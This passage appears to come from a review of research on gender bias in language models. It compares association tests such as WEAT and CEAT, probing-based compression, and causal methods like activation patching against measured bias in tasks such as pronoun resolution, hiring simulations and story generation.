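However, the comparison between the matched words and the career list changed both the words used to measure bias and the words used to alter the vectors. For the matched test, the researchers altered the vectors using the WinoBias words and similar ones. For the career test, they used words related to the WEAT lists. Moving *salary* and *wedding* may hardly affect *carpenter* and *secretary*, in which case we would expect little change in the pronoun task's bias. A fairer comparison would apply both word lists to the same altered vectors.

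The high correlations also come from modified versions of similar vectors. They show that moving occupation words towards or away from *he* and *she* changes the pronoun system's errors, but they don't show that WEAT could rank models that different companies trained on different text. Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, the pronoun system had an F1 gap of about 0.1. Some of that gap probably comes from the pronoun system's own training text, which WEAT can't measure.

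### How easily a classifier can find gender

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* compares CEAT with another intrinsic measure, which tests how easily a classifier can predict gender from a model's vectors. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting occupations from biographies and resolving pronouns. They used either the original training data or a version altered to reduce bias.

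Accuracy alone can be misleading because a classifier may memorise its examples. The researchers therefore trained it in stages. At each stage, the classifier predicts the gender labels of a new batch of examples, and then the researchers add the batch to its training data. A correct and confident prediction costs few bits of information, and a wrong one costs many. The score is named compression:

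$$\text{compression}=\frac{\text{bits needed without the vectors}}{\text{bits needed with the vectors}}$$

With two equally likely genders, encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits without the vectors. If the classifier reduces this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. A value near 1 means the classifier extracted almost no gender information from the vectors.

In the table, bias for occupations is the correlation between the percentage of women in each occupation and the gap in recall between women and men. For pronouns, it is the F1 gap in percentage points. The last column gives the bias after the researchers froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layers on the original data.

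| Task and training data | Compression | CEAT | Bias | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations, examples repeated to balance genders | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupations, examples dropped to balance genders | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pronouns, original | 1.98 | 0.35 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
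| Pronouns, names removed | 2.07 | 0.31 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Pronouns, gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Pronouns, both changes | 1.54 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

In the pronoun task, compression explained 82% of the variation in bias between training runs before retraining and 71% afterwards. CEAT explained 25% before and less than 1% afterwards. For occupations, neither measure explained more than 5% of the variation in the bias shown in the table before retraining. Afterwards, compression explained 30% and CEAT still explained 5%.

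The most important result is in the row for dropped examples. That model had the lowest bias on the occupation task, but retraining its final layer raised the bias from 0.32 to 0.70. The language model's vectors did not change, so no measure of them could have predicted both figures. The researchers call this superficial debiasing and recommend compression as a warning sign, because the bias could return if someone reuses the language model for another task.

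Compression does not directly measure stereotypes. For occupations, a RoBERTa model with random weights had a compression of 5.61, compared with 4.12 for the model trained on the original data. The biographies contain words like *she* and *husband*, and even an untrained network's vectors can retain information about them. For pronouns, the researchers masked the pronouns in the WinoBias sentences and had the classifier predict the stereotypical gender of the occupation word. The strong correlation there is further evidence that an intrinsic measure works best when it closely matches the task.

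Compression was also an imprecise predictor of bias after retraining. The model trained with dropped examples and the one trained without gendered words had nearly the same bias after retraining, 0.70 and 0.71, although one had twice the compression of the other. In the pronoun task, most of the correlation seems to come from the difference between models trained with gender-swapped copies and models trained without them.

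### What changes with prompting

Developers now often adapt a model by prompting it instead of training it further. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), earlier studies found that intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlate weakly after fine-tuning and more strongly with prompting. This makes sense because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and often adds a new output layer, while prompting leaves the parameters unchanged.

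*Bias after Prompting* (2025) avoids some of the mismatch in earlier work by scoring intrinsic and extrinsic bias in the same way. In Llama 3 8B, the gender biases for occupations kept the same direction across prompting methods. But both scores seem to come from the model's predictions rather than the geometry of its vectors, so the result shows that biased predictions persist but does not show that an association test can predict them.

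A study from October 2026 provides a link to word vectors. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) collected 124 gendered concepts, such as a cosmetics store, boxing and calculus. The association of every concept in GloVe had the same direction as the researchers' own label. They then gave four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and measured how the concept changed the odds of a female word coming next:

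$$\Delta=\log\frac{P(\text{female}\mid\text{concept})}{P(\text{male}\mid\text{concept})}-\log\frac{P(\text{female}\mid\text{control})}{P(\text{male}\mid\text{control})}$$

The control sentence mentions no gendered concept, as in "Someone was walking down the street." Compared with this control, the odds of the stereotypical gender rose for 111 of the 124 concepts when the person was directly involved with the concept, for example by shopping at the store, and for 119 when the concept was only nearby. The average shift in log-odds was 0.81 with direct involvement, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and 0.66 when the concept was nearby, which multiplies them by about 1.9.

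The direction of an association in GloVe, a 2014 program, therefore predicted the direction of the newer models' average response for about 90% of the concepts with direct involvement and 96% without it. Models and vectors trained on similar text probably learn many of the same associations. But the researchers chose concepts with clear stereotypes, which makes the direction easier to predict. They used GloVe to check their labels and did not report whether concepts with larger GloVe associations also had larger shifts. A test that gets the direction right for *boxing* and *ballet* might still be useless for ranking *accountant* and *journalist*.

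### Job postings and hiring scores

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports both WEAT scores and simulated hiring decisions. Its agentic job postings were closer to male words than its communal ones were, with WEAT scores of 1.01 to 1.45. Six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles were identical except for gender.

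| Postings | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | 0.42 |

Women scored 0.82 points lower for agentic postings than for communal ones, a significant difference. Men scored 0.26 points lower, which was not significant. The researchers describe this as a penalty for women in agentic jobs. The table fits an advantage for women in communal jobs at least as well, since women and men scored almost the same for agentic jobs and the gap was larger for communal jobs, where women scored higher. Both descriptions are consistent with a stereotype about which jobs suit women.

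The hiring scores came from Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which acted as recruiters. The WEAT scores came from two embedding models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family. An embedding model and a chat model from the same family can have different vectors, so the WEAT scores are only indirect evidence about the recruiters.

The WEAT scores did not predict which part of a job posting affected the recruiters. Job titles alone showed strong associations, with effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, while the descriptions had effect sizes of 1.01 and 1.45. When the recruiters saw only the titles, the difference between agentic and communal jobs was not significant for either gender. When they saw only the descriptions, the difference for women was 0.69 points, nearly as large as with the full postings.

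The results also depended on the role the chat models played. When the same models played job seekers, women's interest in the two kinds of posting differed by only 0.12 points. The postings' text was the same, so a single WEAT score for them could not have predicted both results. Similarly, An and colleagues found that the positions of first names on a gender direction did not reliably reveal bias in predicting occupations.

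### When a model assumes more women than the labour market has

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The model wrote short stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not mention. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics for 2025 would suggest. Association tests can lead people to expect the opposite, that a model will assume most workers are men.

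They then examined 15 of the occupations in 9,600 stories, using a second language model to identify the main character's gender. The odds that the character was female were 2.3 times the base model's odds after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and 3.1 times after the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Odds 3.1 times as high would raise the share of female main characters from 50% to about 76%, or from 10% to about 26%.

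The occupations still followed the stereotypical order. The odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.23 times as high for an engineer and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. A model can therefore make female characters more common in almost every job and still make them much less common in some jobs than in others.

Most association tests measure this order rather than the overall level. Suppose women make up 5% of carpenters, 20% of engineers and 85% of nurses, but 10%, 45% and 98% in a model's stories. The correlation between the two sets of figures is about 0.97, even though the model overstates the share of women in every job. WEAT would also give the same score if every occupation moved towards the female words by the same amount. A model can therefore associate *engineer* more strongly with men than it does *nurse*, and still write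 stories in which engineers are women more often than in reality.

The result counts against using the order to predict a model's default gender. It also shows that counting words in the training text is not enough to predict it. In the example answers used for the first stage of further training, female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, but mentions of most of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Neither fact explains why the odds of a female character more than doubled.

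Gadhia and colleagues did not measure OLMo 3's internal vectors, so their study can't show whether the associations in those vectors changed along with the stories. They also chose some of the 15 occupations because men hold most of those jobs but the model usually wrote about women. A model that invents a female engineer for a story might still rate a real female engineer's application lower than a man's.

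### Testing whether a model uses the information

The same training text could produce both the gender associations in a model's vectors and its behaviour, so a correlation between the two does not show that the model uses the gender information in its vectors. A model can also encode gender information that never affects its output.

*It's How You Ask* presents first names as an example of information that a model encodes but doesn't use. A classifier could detect a name's gender in the vectors of Llama 3.2, but the names had no effect on responses when the researchers instructed the model to sign each email, job application or resignation letter with one. The paper notes that its results come from GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, and it names no other model for this test of responses. If the test used GPT-4, the researchers measured the encoding in one model and the effect on responses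 in another, so the example doesn't show that Llama encodes a name's gender without using it.

A causal test avoids this problem by changing part of a model while it runs and observing the output. In research on gender bias, the approach goes back to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Mediation analysis asks how much of an input's effect on an output passes through a particular component. For a prompt $x$, a changed prompt $x'$, a component $z$ and an output score $y$, the two basic quantities are:

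$$\text{total effect}=y(x')-y(x)$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=y\big(x,\ z\leftarrow z(x')\big)-y(x)$$

A component's indirect effect is the change in the output when the prompt stays the same but the component takes the value it would have had with the changed prompt. In an invented example, $y$ is the log odds of *she* over *he*. It is 1.1 after "The nurse said that" and −2.6 after "The man said that", a total effect of −3.7. In the *nurse* prompt, replacing one layer's vector for *nurse* with its vector for *man* lowers $y$ from 1.1 to 0, an indirect effect of −1.1. About 30% of the total effect can therefore pass through that vector.

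According to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, Vig and colleagues found that the embedding layer, where the model looks up its input vectors, had a stronger effect on gender bias in generated text than any other layer. Everything that later layers do with *nurse* depends on the input vectors, which identify the word, so this result doesn't show that stereotypes are stored only in the embedding layer.

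*It's How You Ask* applies a related method, activation patching, to the phrasing of requests. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version had more of the features that linguists associate with women's language, such as *maybe*, *isn't it?* and *we*, and the other was more direct. Across four models, the first version tended to produce plainer and less formal responses. To find the layers responsible, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 on 1,034 pairs of prompts, replaced one layer's vectors with those from the more direct version, and measured how much the predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of word probabilities $p$ and $q$ is:

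$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Because the change was largest in layers 0 to 7 and then declined gradually, the researchers conclude that the early layers matter most.

The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it appears in the figures. The divergence is large whenever the predictions change, whether they become more like those for the direct version or just become disordered. Replacing the vectors with those from an unrelated request would show how much of the change comes from disruption alone. The result also depends on which tokens' vectors the researchers replaced. If they had replaced every token's vector in prompts of equal length, all later calculations would have matched the other run exactly, and every layer would have given the same divergence. The decline with depth may therefore be partly due to tokens that kept their original vectors or to prompts of different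 lengths.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added a vector for women-associated phrasing at layer 5, and the model's responses contained more hedging. The responses stayed coherent only when the vector's strength was within a narrow range, probably because its direction also carries other information the model needs.

Removing information is another way to test whether a model uses it. When Cyberey and colleagues removed a gender direction, the gap between male and female answers nearly disappeared in one model but only halved in another. A similar intervention in a vision-language model changed its guesses about nurses. In both cases, the researchers tested the vectors and behaviour of the same model, unlike in the recruitment study.

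*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) provides the strongest recent argument for measuring internal associations, because it found bias inside models whose behaviour seemed fair. Fuentes and Mueller searched several open-weight models for directions that represent how competent a user is. They confirmed that moving the models' vectors along these directions changed how the models answered questions and performed a hiring task. A user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected where the vectors fell along the competence direction, even in cases where tests of the output found no difference between groups.

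This could mean that the models have a bias that a different prompt or task would reveal. It could also mean that the demographic shifts are too small to matter, since an experimenter can push a vector much further than a user's gender does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could shift the competence vector by the amount a change of gender produces and check whether any decision changes.
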